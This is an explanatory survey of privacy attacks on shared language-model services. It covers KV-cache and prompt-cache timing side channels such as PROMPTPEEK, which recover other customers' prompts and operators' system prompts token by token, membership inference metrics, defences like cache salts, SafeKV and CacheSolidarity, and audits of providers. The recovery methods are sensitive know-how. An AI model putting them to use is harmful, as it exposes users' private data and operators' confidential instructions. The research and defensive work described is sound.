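# Side-channel and membership inference attacks on shared AI systems

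## How AI systems are shared and what can leak

In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secret data from an observable by-product of a computation, such as its duration. In a membership inference attack, the attacker determines whether a given record is in the data that a system learned from or holds. Both predate chatbots. Early side-channel attacks targeted encryption hardware, and early membership inference attacks targeted published statistics on human genomes. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar services, are a new target for both because a small number of models now handle private text from very many people.

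People who share an AI model usually also share the queues, chips and memory used for their requests. Security researchers call them tenants, meaning customers or users who share a service or machine and do not trust each other. What one tenant can learn about another depends on how the service handles a request.

### From prompt to answer

When a user sends a question to a chatbot, the service usually adds other text, such as the operator's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and sometimes relevant documents. A tokenizer then splits the whole prompt into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A scheduler queues the request until a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs these models, has room for it.

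The model works in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decoding, it produces the rest one at a time, adding each new token to the input for the next. For every token, each layer of the model computes a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers that the model uses to relate later tokens to this one. The server stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that the model does not have to recompute them for the whole text at every step.

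The KV cache takes up a lot of memory. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size per token as 2 × L × H × D × b bytes, where the 2 accounts for keys and values, L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) in each layer, D the length of each key or value list, and b the bytes per number. A model built like Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and lists of 128 numbers at 2 bytes each, so it needs 320 KiB per token. A prompt of about 128,000 tokens fills about 40 GiB, half the memory of a common data-centre GPU. A hundred simultaneous requests, each a quarter of that length, need nearly 1 TiB.

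Servers run strangers' requests together because prefill and decoding use the hardware differently. Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. Decoding does little arithmetic per step but has to fetch the model's parameters and the KV cache from memory each time, so memory speed limits it (*Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage*, 2026). Li and colleagues estimate that a 32,000-token answer to a 128,000-token prompt involves reading roughly 1.5 petabytes of cached keys and values. A GPU that decoded for one user at a time would leave most of its arithmetic capacity unused while it waited for memory. Servers therefore decode many requests as a batch, so that one pass over the parameters serves all of them. In the usual form, continuous batching, the scheduler updates the batch after every decoding step, replacing finished requests with waiting ones.

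Most chat services also stream their responses, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it, so that users don't have to wait for the full response. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, protects the contents of the packets but doesn't hide their size or timing. McDonald and Bar Or explain in *Whisper Leak* (2025) that an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant, and they stress that this is a known property of TLS, not a flaw in the cryptography.

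Timing can also depend on the text. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one cause, a common shortcut called speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them in a single step. Predictable text comes out faster than surprising text because the large model has to redo the work when predictions fail the check.

### Why sharing saves money

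Batching spreads the expense of running the model over many users, and servers save more by not repeating the same prefill. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the prompts "Draft a letter to my landlord" and "Draft a letter to my doctor" produce identical cache entries up to the last word. Adding "Please" to the start of one prompt would leave no entries that a server could reuse for the other. Wu, Zhang and colleagues describe in *I Know What You Asked* how two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, match prompts this way across users and keep old entries for as long as memory allows.

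A prompt cache is a KV cache that the server keeps after a request and reuses when a later request begins with the same tokens. Reuse can shorten the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) measured this delay in *PrefixBench-H100* for a model with 7.6 billion parameters on a single Nvidia H100. When requests shared their first 8,192 tokens, reuse cut the median delay in vLLM from 345 to 53 milliseconds. With 2,048 shared tokens it cut the delay from 92 to 37 milliseconds, and with no shared tokens it made no difference. The pattern was much the same in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving program, and both programs now enable reuse by default.

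Providers pass part of the saving on to customers. Anthropic's documentation page *Prompt caching* lists input to Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens, or $0.20 when the tokens come from the cache. A 100,000-token prompt costs 80 cents without caching. With caching, the first request costs a dollar because writing to the cache carries a surcharge, and a repeat costs 2 cents. OpenAI enables prompt caching by default and discounts reused tokens by up to 95%. An agent that resends a growing conversation with every action would be far more expensive without caching, so not many operators will switch it off altogether as a defence.

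Prompt caching and batching both make one tenant's response times depend on what other tenants do. When tenants share a prompt cache, how long one customer waits can depend on the text of another's prompt, and attacks on shared caches exploit this link. Batching makes the link harder to detect. In measurements by Shewale and colleagues, with 4,096 shared tokens and the cache equally effective throughout, the median delay in vLLM rose from 42 milliseconds for a single request to 759 milliseconds for a burst of 32. Ordinary load can change response times more than a cache hit does, so an attacker has to separate the two effects.

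### The data at stake

Five kinds of data recur in the literature. The first is training data, the enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, that a model learns from in its initial training (pretraining). It contains personal details and copyrighted works, and Du and colleagues note that most leading developers do not disclose its sources. The second is fine-tuning data, a smaller collection of a company's own, such as customer correspondence or medical notes, which companies often use to train a finished model further. Both kinds remain in the deployed model only through their influence on its parameters, so nobody can look up a record in it directly.

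Document stores and agent memory hold actual text. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents from a store, such as a firm's contracts or a hospital's guidelines, to answer each question. Agent memory is a lasting store that an AI agent writes to during use and reads in later sessions. It may record where a user lives, what work they do and what they prefer. An operator can delete an entry from either store, but it is hard to remove something a model learned in training.

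Live prompts and answers are the shortest-lived of the five and perhaps the most personal, since people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces. They pass over the network in seconds and stay in caches for minutes. An entry in Anthropic's prompt cache, for example, lasts five minutes by default, and each use resets the timer.

### Two kinds of inference

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a glossary entry for *side channel* that covers inferring a secret from a program's non-functional characteristics, such as execution time or memory use, and from the physical effects of running it, such as power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. These characteristics or effects must vary with the secret to reveal it. Programmers create such variation whenever they let a program skip work that a particular input makes unnecessary. For example, *SparSEEty* (2026)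 concerns the extraction of tokens from serving systems that exploit sparsity by skipping calculations that matter little for the text being processed.

Hacking usually means defeating a control, for example by using a stolen password to open an account or exploiting a bug to read protected files. A side-channel attacker can leave every control intact. The encryption holds and the server sends each answer to the right customer, while the attacker only measures what is visible from outside. Du and colleagues point out that such attacks can therefore go unnoticed by both the user and the provider. The leaks are also awkward to fix because there may be no bug, and the cause is often a useful optimisation working as intended.

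Membership inference has a narrower aim, which NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines as determining whether a particular record was part of the training dataset. The same question applies to document stores and agent memories. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, state it as a game. A challenger draws a training set, trains a model on it, and flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from that set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker may query the model and must say which it was. Both kinds of record must come from the same source, since otherwise the attacker could win by noticing, say, that the record is newer than the training data.

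In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and learns only whether it was in the training data. Verbatim extraction reveals more, because the attacker gets the model to output training text they did not have. An attacker can combine the two by getting a model to output thousands of passages that might be training text, then using a membership test to pick out those that probably are.

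Learning only whether a person's record was in a model's training data can be enough to harm them. If a model was trained only on the records of patients with HIV, confirming that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) use this example in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* but doubt that it is typical. They argue that an attacker can be certain of a person's hidden attribute only if the training data cover a whole population, since otherwise someone else might match the description, and that membership in such data is no secret. The argument is persuasive for attributes such as income. It is weaker where membership itself is sensitive, as with records from an addiction clinic, a case they list separately. Their review also covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and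 not language models.

Differential privacy, the main formal defence, guarantees that adding or removing one unit of data, such as one person's record, changes the probability of any output only slightly.

### Four positions for an attacker

What an attacker can observe depends on where the attacker stands. Attacks on shared AI systems start from four main positions.

The attacker may be another customer of the service, with an ordinary account and no special rights. This customer's requests share queues and memory with the victim's, and the customer can time the replies. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker like this who also knows the tokenizer and how the serving program behaves by default. Providers tend to publish their tokenizers because they bill by the token.

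A network observer, such as an internet provider, a government agency or somebody on the same café Wi-Fi, can record encrypted traffic without having an account. The observer sees the size and timing of packets and, in the simplest case, sends no traffic.

An attacker's program running on the same processor or graphics card as the model can observe the traces that the model's work leaves in shared components. One such component is the processor's cache, a small, fast memory separate from the KV cache. The attack does not require a cloud service. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) is about reconstructing a locally run model's output from cache traces.

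Finally, an attacker may only query the model and study its replies, sometimes along with the probabilities the model assigned to each token. This is called black-box access, and most work on membership inference assumes it, at least nominally. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, observe that some papers claiming a black-box setting give the attacker a sample of the training data, a stronger position that they call grey-box. White-box access, which exposes the model's parameters, suits a developer's internal audit better than a real attack.

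An attacker who is a paying customer can measure how other people's requests affect the system they share. An attacker who asks questions examines the content of the answers for signs of what the system has learned or stored. A paying customer can also ask questions, so the same attacker can use both methods.

### How to measure success

In nearly all these attacks, the attacker computes a score for each record or conversation and flags those above a threshold. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of members (or target conversations) that the attack flags. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members (or other conversations) that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Researchers summarize performance over all thresholds with the AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing,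 and 1 is perfect.

Averages of this kind can be very misleading. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. By the definition just given, its AUC is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5, or 0.5005 (the paper puts it at about 51%). This makes the attack look like a failure, even though it exposes one member in a thousand with certainty.

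Carlini and colleagues also show that an attack can beat chance on average yet fail where its guesses should be most reliable. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, kept another 25,000 aside, and guessed that a picture was a member of the training set if the model's error on it was small. These guesses were right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of pictures with the smallest errors. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified no members. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the main measure of an attack should be its true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, and later work has largely adopted this measure.

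Even that number does not tell an attacker how far to trust a flag. For this one needs the precision, the share of flagged items that are real. It depends on p, the share of real targets among everything the attacker examines. Jebreel and colleagues give the formula:

precision = (p × true-positive rate) / (p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

Suppose an observer is looking for one conversation among 10,000, with an attack that has a 50% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The expected number of hits is half a conversation. One per cent of the other 9,999 conversations is about 100 false alarms. The precision is 0.5 / 100.5, or roughly 0.5%, so about 199 of every 200 flags point at the wrong conversation. The attack itself is not at fault, as the same two rates give very different results when targets are more common:

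| Real targets | Expected hits per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2,500 | 50 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 90 | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5% |

Many experiments test equal numbers of members and non-members, which corresponds to the top row. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) criticizes papers on membership inference for repeatedly inferring severe risks from such tests. It adds that most of these papers plot their results in a way that hides the only region of interest, where an attack finds few members but is nearly always right. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) reports an attack that works in that region. Once non-members outnumbered members by more than ten to one, three other attacks stopped being a threat, but this one still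 identified some vulnerable members with a precision close to 100%.

How precise an attack must be depends partly on the attacker. Jebreel and colleagues require a precision of at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a real member, arguing that below this the person concerned could plausibly deny the inference. To reach 95% when searching for one conversation in 10,000, an attack with the same 50% true-positive rate could raise only about one false alarm per 380,000 innocent conversations. A secret police force willing to question a few innocent people for every real dissident could accept much lower precision.

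Repeated observation, a possibility that McDonald and Bar Or raise, also changes the precision. Suppose one person in 10,000 returns to the target topic in every conversation, nobody else ever touches it, and the attack's errors are independent of each other. An observer who waits for two flags in two conversations has a true-positive rate of 25% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which raises the precision to 20%. Requiring three flags in three conversations raises it to about 93%. Independence is a generous assumption, however, because a person whose harmless habits resemble the target topic will set off the same false alarm repeatedly.

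## Recovering another user's prompt from a shared cache

In the PROMPTPEEK attack, one customer of a shared language model recovers another customer's prompt by sending guesses and observing which of them the server has already processed. Wu and colleagues presented it at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2025. The attacker has an ordinary account and never sees the victim's traffic, but both customers' requests use the same prompt cache.

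### How a cache hit becomes visible

Two prompts that start with the same tokens produce identical cache entries up to the first difference. The entries don't depend on who sent the prompt, so a server can reuse one customer's entries for another customer's prompt without changing the answer.

SGLang keeps cache entries in a tree that branches where prompts diverge. It can match a new request token by token, so an attacker can test guesses one token at a time. vLLM splits prompts into blocks, which were 16 tokens long in the set-up that Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) tested in *CacheSolidarity*. It labels each block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block and the text before it, and reuses a block only when the hashes match. An attacker therefore has to guess a whole block correctly, which is practical mainly when most of its text is already known.

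PROMPTPEEK relies on the order of replies, so the attacker needs no precise clock. When requests are waiting, SGLang's default scheduler first serves those whose openings match the most cached tokens. The attacker sends a group of filler requests, then several requests that each guess the next token, then a second group of fillers. The fillers match as many cached tokens as a correct guess does, so the reply to a correct guess arrives between the replies to the two groups. A wrong guess matches one token fewer and is answered after all the fillers.

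Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, use the time to first token. They estimate how much caching a single token reduces this time for a 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Computing the token's cache entry takes about 14 billion operations, or 45 microseconds at the chip's top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Loading a stored entry from memory takes about 0.35 microseconds, roughly 130 times less. For a 70-billion-parameter model stored at reduced precision, they estimate 450 microseconds to compute the entry and 0.22 microseconds to load it.

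A half-millisecond difference in delay is easily lost in a server's normal fluctuations, so Song and colleagues compared each guess with a request that was sure to miss the cache, sent at nearly the same moment. With one comparison, they recognised 88% of real hits on the 70-billion-parameter model but mistook 10% of misses for hits. When they took ten readings and required more than five to indicate a hit, the rates improved to 99% and 0.3%. This method works with any scheduler. Switching to first-come, first-served scheduling removes the signal that PROMPTPEEK relies on, but not the difference in delay.

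### Why guessing one token at a time is cheap

A cache match confirms a correct opening even if everything after it is wrong, so an attacker can guess a prompt one token at a time, keeping each token that matches. Suppose the attacker has 10 plausible candidates for each of the next 6 tokens. Guessing them one at a time takes at most 10 tries per token, or 60 in total, while testing only complete phrases could take up to a million. In general, k candidates at each of n positions require at most k × n tests instead of kⁿ.

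To make the short lists, the attacker privately runs a language model that has the same tokenizer as the target and ranks the most likely next tokens. Wu and colleagues needed fewer than ten guesses for over 90% of tokens, but a few extremely hard tokens made the average much higher. In a question about the division of the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. If the attacker can't guess a token, they can't recover anything after it. Nouns and words tied to a user's secrets, which are often what an attacker most wants, were harder to recover than words such as "how" and "the".

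### What PROMPTPEEK recovered

Wu and colleagues ran Llama2-13B with SGLang on one 80 GB A100 and tested attackers with three levels of prior knowledge. An attacker who knew nothing about the prompt succeeded in 95% of cases on average. One who knew the user's input and wanted the template around it, which may be a company's trade secret, succeeded in 98%. One who knew the template and wanted the user's input succeeded in 99%.

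These averages count partial recovery as success. The share of prompts that the attacker recovered completely was much lower in the hardest case:

| Attacker's knowledge | Type of prompt | Success, including partial | Complete recovery | Guesses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fill-in template | 87% | 31% | 4,843 |
| None | Role-play | 100% | 78% | 1,502 |
| None | Instruction | 100% | 90% | 2,183 |
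| Template | Fill-in template | 96% | 94% | 3,115 |
| Template | Role-play | 100% | 99% | 1,234 |
| Template | Instruction | 100% | over 99% | 948 |

The fill-in templates came from an online prompt marketplace and contained typos, emojis and odd formatting, which the attacker's model predicted badly.

An attacker who knows the template has little left to guess. One template in the tests asked for a diet and exercise plan and had slots for gender, age, weight and height. The attacker recovered all four ("male", "35", "90kg", "5 feet 9 inches") with 60 requests. Partial recovery can also do harm. From a prompt that used a long financial template, the attacker obtained a monthly income of $4,000 and a list of regular expenses before getting stuck.

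The figure of 60 leaves out the fillers. Under the paper's rule, each of the two groups of fillers must be larger than the server's maximum batch, which was 16 requests here, so every round needs at least 34 fillers. Wu and colleagues sent guesses one per round in these trials, which brings the total for the four attributes to at least 2,100 requests. An attacker can reduce the number of rounds by sending several guesses together. The trials also had only one victim and no other customers competing for memory.

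### The conditions for recovery

When other customers are using the server, the attacker has to finish before it evicts the victim's entries. SGLang and vLLM discard the least recently used entries once memory is full. Pennas and colleagues measured the parameters of Llama2-13B at about 24 GB, which leaves around 55 GB of an 80 GB card for the cache. Wu and colleagues assume that each token takes roughly 1 MB, so the cache would hold about 55,000 tokens. If customers together sent one request per second, and each request and its answer used 300 tokens, they would fill the cache in about three minutes.

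Wu and colleagues simulated customers who each sent 40 requests every three hours, ChatGPT's limit at the time. The average length of the recovered text held steady up to 200 customers, who together send less than one request per second, and fell markedly beyond that. With 200 customers, the recovered text also became shorter once usable memory dropped below 70 GB. Many newer models store fewer keys and values per token, which gives the attacker more time. On Llama3-8B, one such model, the attacker fully recovered all 153 role-play prompts at every level of knowledge. Servers that move old cache entries to ordinary memory or disk also give the attacker more time.

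The attacker's own requests also take up space in the shared cache. Recovery worked best with about 40 guesses per batch, since smaller batches took too long and larger ones filled the cache. Rate limits would slow the attack further. At a limit of 40 requests every three hours, the 2,100 requests for the four attributes would take more than six days. Customers who pay by the token usually face much looser limits.

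The attacker's guesses also leave cache entries, so a repeated guess may produce a hit that reveals nothing about the victim. Song and colleagues cleared their test server's cache by sending 15 unrelated requests of about 200 tokens, which took around five seconds and worked in all 10,000 trials. Clearing the cache also deletes the victim's entries, and a private prompt that its author sends only once does not return. This was a minor problem for Song and colleagues because their main target was a chatbot's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which returns to the cache whenever anyone uses the chatbot.

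Song and colleagues mostly recovered only the openings of system prompts, even though these are a reusable target. They chose 200 victim prompts from a collection of over 350,000 synthetic system prompts and trained the attacker's predictor on the rest. The attack recovered tokens with 89% accuracy and needed an average of 5.57 guesses per token. Each guess required ten readings and ten comparison readings, so a token took about 111 requests. The attack recovered an average of 18 tokens in the 50 most successful cases and 12 in the top 100. The longest recovery was 81 tokens. They attribute the short recoveries to the predictor, which they had trained for only a few hours on one GPU, rather than to the timing.

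Load affects the timing signal separately from eviction. Pennas and colleagues measured the signal on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The timing gap between cache hits and misses grew with model size and the length of the reused text, and it was negligible for the smallest model. It was smaller on an H100 than on an A100, a slower GPU. As the request rate rose, queuing delays made hits and misses nearly indistinguishable. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) also examines this kind of contention. Operators can hardly rely on contention for protection, because an attacker can wait until traffic is low.

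### From one GPU to a large service

In a simulation on one GPU, the attacker's guess always reaches the machine that holds the victim's entries. In a service with 100 identical servers and random routing, only one guess in a hundred would. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and left the public cloud to future work. Random routing also makes the cache less useful, so several serving systems send requests to a machine that already holds a matching opening. This makes the obstacle smaller, because it directs the attacker's guesses to the victim's entries as well.

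Three other differences make the attack harder. Network delays add noise to the timing, so the attacker needs more repetitions to average it out. Large providers may cache only long prompts (over 1,024 tokens at OpenAI, according to Pennas and colleagues), so the attacker must already know a long opening to begin. The attacker also doesn't normally know whose prompt they are recovering. Wu and colleagues note exceptions, such as a coworker known to use a particular template or a banking assistant whose template includes the customer's name and account number.

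The PROMPTPEEK figures therefore show that the leak exists and can be precise, but they do not estimate how often an attacker would succeed against a large commercial service. The underlying timing difference persists in newer software. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured it for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 with vLLM 0.26.0, where a cached request received its first token in 22% of the time an uncached one needed.

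Confirming a suspicion about a long text is much easier than recovering an unknown one, because the attacker can look for the time saved on thousands of tokens at once. Song and colleagues built a document summariser that sent all its users' files to DeepSeek, a commercial model provider, under a single account. The attacker, an ordinary user of the summariser, submitted documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and timed the replies. If the first token arrived within two seconds, the attacker concluded that somebody else had recently uploaded the same document. This test was 89% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 5%. A match could reveal which company an investment firm is studying or which lawsuit a law firm is working on.

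Half of the victim's documents in this test came from the attacker's list. If 89% is the true-positive rate and only one in a hundred documents on the list had been uploaded, about 15% of the attacker's flags would be correct. A lawyer checking for one particular file starts with much better odds than someone who tries thousands.

Song and colleagues also examined semantic caches, which store finished answers and reuse them for questions with a similar meaning. The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact words, and can recognize a hit because it takes milliseconds where a new answer can take seconds. In a test with GPTCache, a semantic cache program, the attacker tried to find out whether a request mentioned a named person with a particular illness. Five probes detected 95.4% of such requests, with an average false-positive rate of 5.6%. That rate was only 0.5% for unrelated requests but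 15.2% for those that mentioned the same person with a different illness, so the attack was better at detecting that someone had asked about a person's health than at identifying the illness.

### Defences and their costs

The most reliable defence is to give each user a separate cache. vLLM offers this through a cache salt, a value that the operator attaches to a request and vLLM includes in the fingerprint of the request's blocks. Requests with different salts never match, even if their text is identical. The vLLM developers added the option after the leak was listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2025-46570, but vLLM still doesn't separate users by default. Addagada combined a salt with several other safeguards and found in 1,000 simulated trials that the salt alone accounted for the whole reduction in successful attacks, but did not test the defence on real hardware.

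Separating users' caches slows responses more when different users often send the same text, as happens when a service puts the same long instructions before every question. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63% in three collections of prompts. Separate caches lengthened the time to first token by 2% to 9% for Llama-2-13B and by 8% to 39% for the 70-billion-parameter version. In multi-turn conversations with larger models, the increase was 50% for Qwen3-235B and 118% for DeepSeek-R1. Pennas and colleagues found almost no added delay when users repeated only their own text.

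A server can also add delay, either by holding back fast replies until they look like slow ones or by varying all delays at random. Random variation adds noise that the attacker can average out, and doubling its size forces the attacker to take about four times as many readings. Holding replies back works better, but Chu and colleagues argue that it would lose most of the time caching saves, because cache hits would have to wait as long as unusually slow misses. They cite savings of up to 73% in the time to first token. The provider would still save computation, so the loss would mainly affect users. Delaying only the first token may not be enough. The defence in *Mirage* (2026) assumes an attacker who observes the timing of the whole streamed reply.

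Song and colleagues suggest reusing cache entries only in groups of at least K tokens, so that the attacker has to guess several at once. With ten candidates per token, moving from one token to four should raise the maximum number of guesses from 10 to 10,000. The effect was much weaker in their simulation, where the attacker's recovery rate fell from 91.5% to 49.0% and the number of requests per token rose from 215 to 471. Common phrases are easy to guess as a unit, and a saving of four tokens is easier to time than a saving of one. The defence protects unusual names and numbers better than these averages suggest.

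#### Sharing only what seems safe

Chu and colleagues' own system, SafeKV, treats every new cache entry as private and shares it only after a check has found nothing sensitive. The check has three stages:

- Fixed rules look for patterns such as phone numbers and ID numbers.
- A small language model reads what the rules let through.
- The large model that the service already runs decides doubtful cases, which make up fewer than 8% of requests.

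All this happens in the background, so users don't wait for it. In the multi-turn tests, the extra delay fell from 50% with separate caches to 12% with SafeKV for Qwen3-235B, and from 118% to 34% for DeepSeek-R1.

CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, records which user created each cache entry and doesn't examine the text. When a second user reuses an entry, the system flags it, and from then on nobody can reuse another user's entries beyond that point. Suppose Anna's prompt contains a standard template followed by her account number. If an attacker sends the template with a wrong number, the system flags the end of the shared text, and the attacker's next guess can't hit Anna's entries for the account number. Anna can still reuse all her entries.

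The bookkeeping adds 0.007 milliseconds per request. In tests by Pennas and colleagues, CacheSolidarity stayed within 5% to 10% of unrestricted sharing, with up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower delay than separate caches. It also outperformed SafeKV on a single GPU, though that comparison is somewhat unfavourable to SafeKV. The team had to rebuild SafeKV because its code isn't public, and its checking model had to share that GPU with the main model. With a separate GPU for the checks, the two systems performed similarly.

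CacheSolidarity can't protect a secret in the first cache entry of a prompt, where there is no earlier entry to flag, and it can't stop an attacker whose first guess is right. Pennas and colleagues found secrets in the first entry of at most 1.35% of prompts in four collections, and their simulated attacker guessed right on the first try 3.24% of the time on average. A targeted attacker could do far better. If a template has a slot for a positive or negative test result, even a blind first guess will be right about half the time. Pennas and colleagues recommend separate caches where security must be absolute.

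SafeKV and CacheSolidarity share entries only from the start of a prompt, so a private word near the beginning makes everything after it unusable for other users. *CachePrune*, by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), several of whom also wrote PROMPTPEEK, avoids this loss. It cuts out the tokens that a detector marks as private and stores the passages of at least 128 tokens between them. A later request can reuse such a passage even when different text precedes it. The passage's cached entries then no longer fit their context exactly, so the server recomputes a quarter of them. In one collection of prompts with retrieved documents, the detector marked only 0.2% of the tokens as private.

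On three test collections, CachePrune reduced the time to first token from 797 to 273 milliseconds, from 1,675 to 705, and from 1,554 to 342 (a factor of 4.5). The quality score of the answers fell from 0.30 to 0.28 on one collection and from 0.25 to 0.23 on another, and didn't change on the third. These conditions were favourable, because each request followed a near-copy that differed only in its private words. The baseline was also a server that reused nothing between requests, rather than one with a separate cache for each user. In real chat logs, with the privacy filter off, CachePrune could reuse between 31% and 50% of the text.

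### When a detector misses private text

SafeKV and CachePrune protect only the text that their detectors recognise as private. If a detector misses private text, other users can hit the cache entries for that text, and the original attack becomes possible again. Marking harmless text as private makes the server repeat some work.

Detectors tend to fail on unfamiliar formats. Chu and colleagues tested Piiranha, a detector with a reported accuracy of 99.4%, on 16 types of personal data that were new to it, and it found only 33.4% of the data. In SafeKV's own tests, the fixed rules alone identified fewer than 40% of cases and the small language model about 97%. The small model's accuracy fell to roughly 50% when sensitivity depended on a longer context, though DeepSeek-R1 still exceeded 90%. Pennas and colleagues' reconstruction of SafeKV missed the secrets in about 3% of prompts, including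 "I pick up insulin weekly" and an email address with its punctuation spelled out.

SafeKV has a second defence for such cases. It monitors the ratio of different users to total hits for each cache entry, and makes the entry private again if the pattern looks like probing. In a test, this reduced the attacker's AUC to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. It doesn't protect information the attacker has already learned, and the right trigger is hard to choose because one persistent account lowers the ratio, while an attacker with many accounts raises it. Chu and colleagues describe a low ratio as the warning sign in one part of their paper and a high ratio in another.

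Wu and colleagues tested CachePrune by removing up to 20% of the detector's marks on private tokens. The attacker recovered no private tokens exactly when all of them were marked, and recovered more as marks were removed. The researchers assumed unlimited guessing and regard the results as an upper bound. CachePrune also makes a missed name harder to recover than an ordinary prompt cache would, because a stored passage matches only as a whole and the attacker can't confirm the name piece by piece. Even with perfect marking, a language model that saw only the unmarked words reconstructed 2.2% of the private tokens exactly, and 6.4% by a semantic measure that also counts different wordings with the same meaning.

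An operator can avoid depending on a detector by treating everything users write as private and sharing only the operator's own instructions and public documents. CachePrune has a setting for this. In Chu and colleagues' tests with common instructions of about 8,000 tokens, sharing only those instructions was slightly faster than SafeKV. The instructions remain in the shared cache, however, and Song and colleagues recovered parts of such instructions from one. Their attack required a chatbot that also accepted raw prompts without the operator's template. An operator with confidential instructions can switch that feature off.

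## Do commercial services keep customers' caches apart?

One customer can probe another's prompts through a cache only if the service lets them share it. Outsiders can't inspect a provider's servers, so researchers open two accounts, one as the victim and one as the attacker, and check whether the attacker's requests hit the victim's cache entries. Three such audits between autumn 2024 and summer 2026 found widespread sharing at first. Several providers then fixed it, but auditors also found the same leak at companies that resell access to the providers' models.

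### Response times at 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, timed the responses of 17 providers in September and early October 2024. To guarantee a cache miss, they sent a new prompt of 5,000 random letters, each counted as one token. To produce a possible hit, they sent a random prompt from the victim's account, then one from the attacker's account that began with the same 4,750 letters but ended differently. Two random prompts have less than a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of sharing even their first 15 tokens, so accidental matches were practically impossible. They limited every response to one token so that the response time equalled the time to first token.

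Gu and colleagues collected 250 response times for primed prompts and 250 for fresh prompts, then compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible waiting time, the test compares the share of primed prompts answered by then with the share of fresh prompts, and it takes the largest gap, D. If the provider doesn't cache, only chance can produce a gap, and the p-value is the probability that chance would produce one at least as large as D. They reported caching only when p was below 10⁻⁸, and set a stricter limit when they ran several tests on one service.

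With 250 readings on each side, p is roughly exp(−250 × D²), so D had to reach about 0.27. For example, if 20% of fresh prompts got an answer within 300 milliseconds, about 47% of primed prompts would have to do so. This strict threshold makes a false positive very unlikely, but the test will miss a leak that occurs only occasionally. If only one primed prompt in ten hits the cache, the true gap can't exceed 0.1, which is well below 0.27.

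The audit first tested one user repeating their own prompt, then two users in the same organisation (an account that the members of a company share), and finally strangers. Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers and sharing between strangers at 7: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. The eighth was Anthropic, whose Claude 3 Haiku shared cache entries only within an organisation, as did OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Both companies had documented this, so the result also confirmed that the test worked.

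At OpenAI and Azure, unrelated customers shared a cache for an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for search. Tests detected the sharing only after the victim had sent each prompt 25 times, probably because several servers kept separate caches. At most of the other providers, one request was enough.

The count of eight is a minimum because the timing test missed DeepSeek, which also cached prompts. DeepSeek reported cache hits in its responses, but the test found no difference in response time between hits and misses. The reported hits showed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

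Gu and colleagues then tried to recover unknown prompts token by token and failed. They could recognise a long cached opening fairly well, but could not reliably detect one additional token. The test also lost power as prompts became much shorter than 1,000 tokens, and cache entries left by their own probes spoiled repeated measurements. They considered the simulated recovery by Song and colleagues unlikely to be a real threat at the time, because it ran without network delays and needed more than 200 measurements per token.

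The researchers informed the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as stopping cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model.

### The leak returns through a relay

A relay passes its customers' requests on to model providers, often under its own account. Customers use relays to reach many models with one account and one bill. OpenRouter, a large relay, reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens a month. If a provider separates caches by organisation and OpenRouter sends all requests under its own organisation, the provider's caching doesn't separate OpenRouter's customers from one another.

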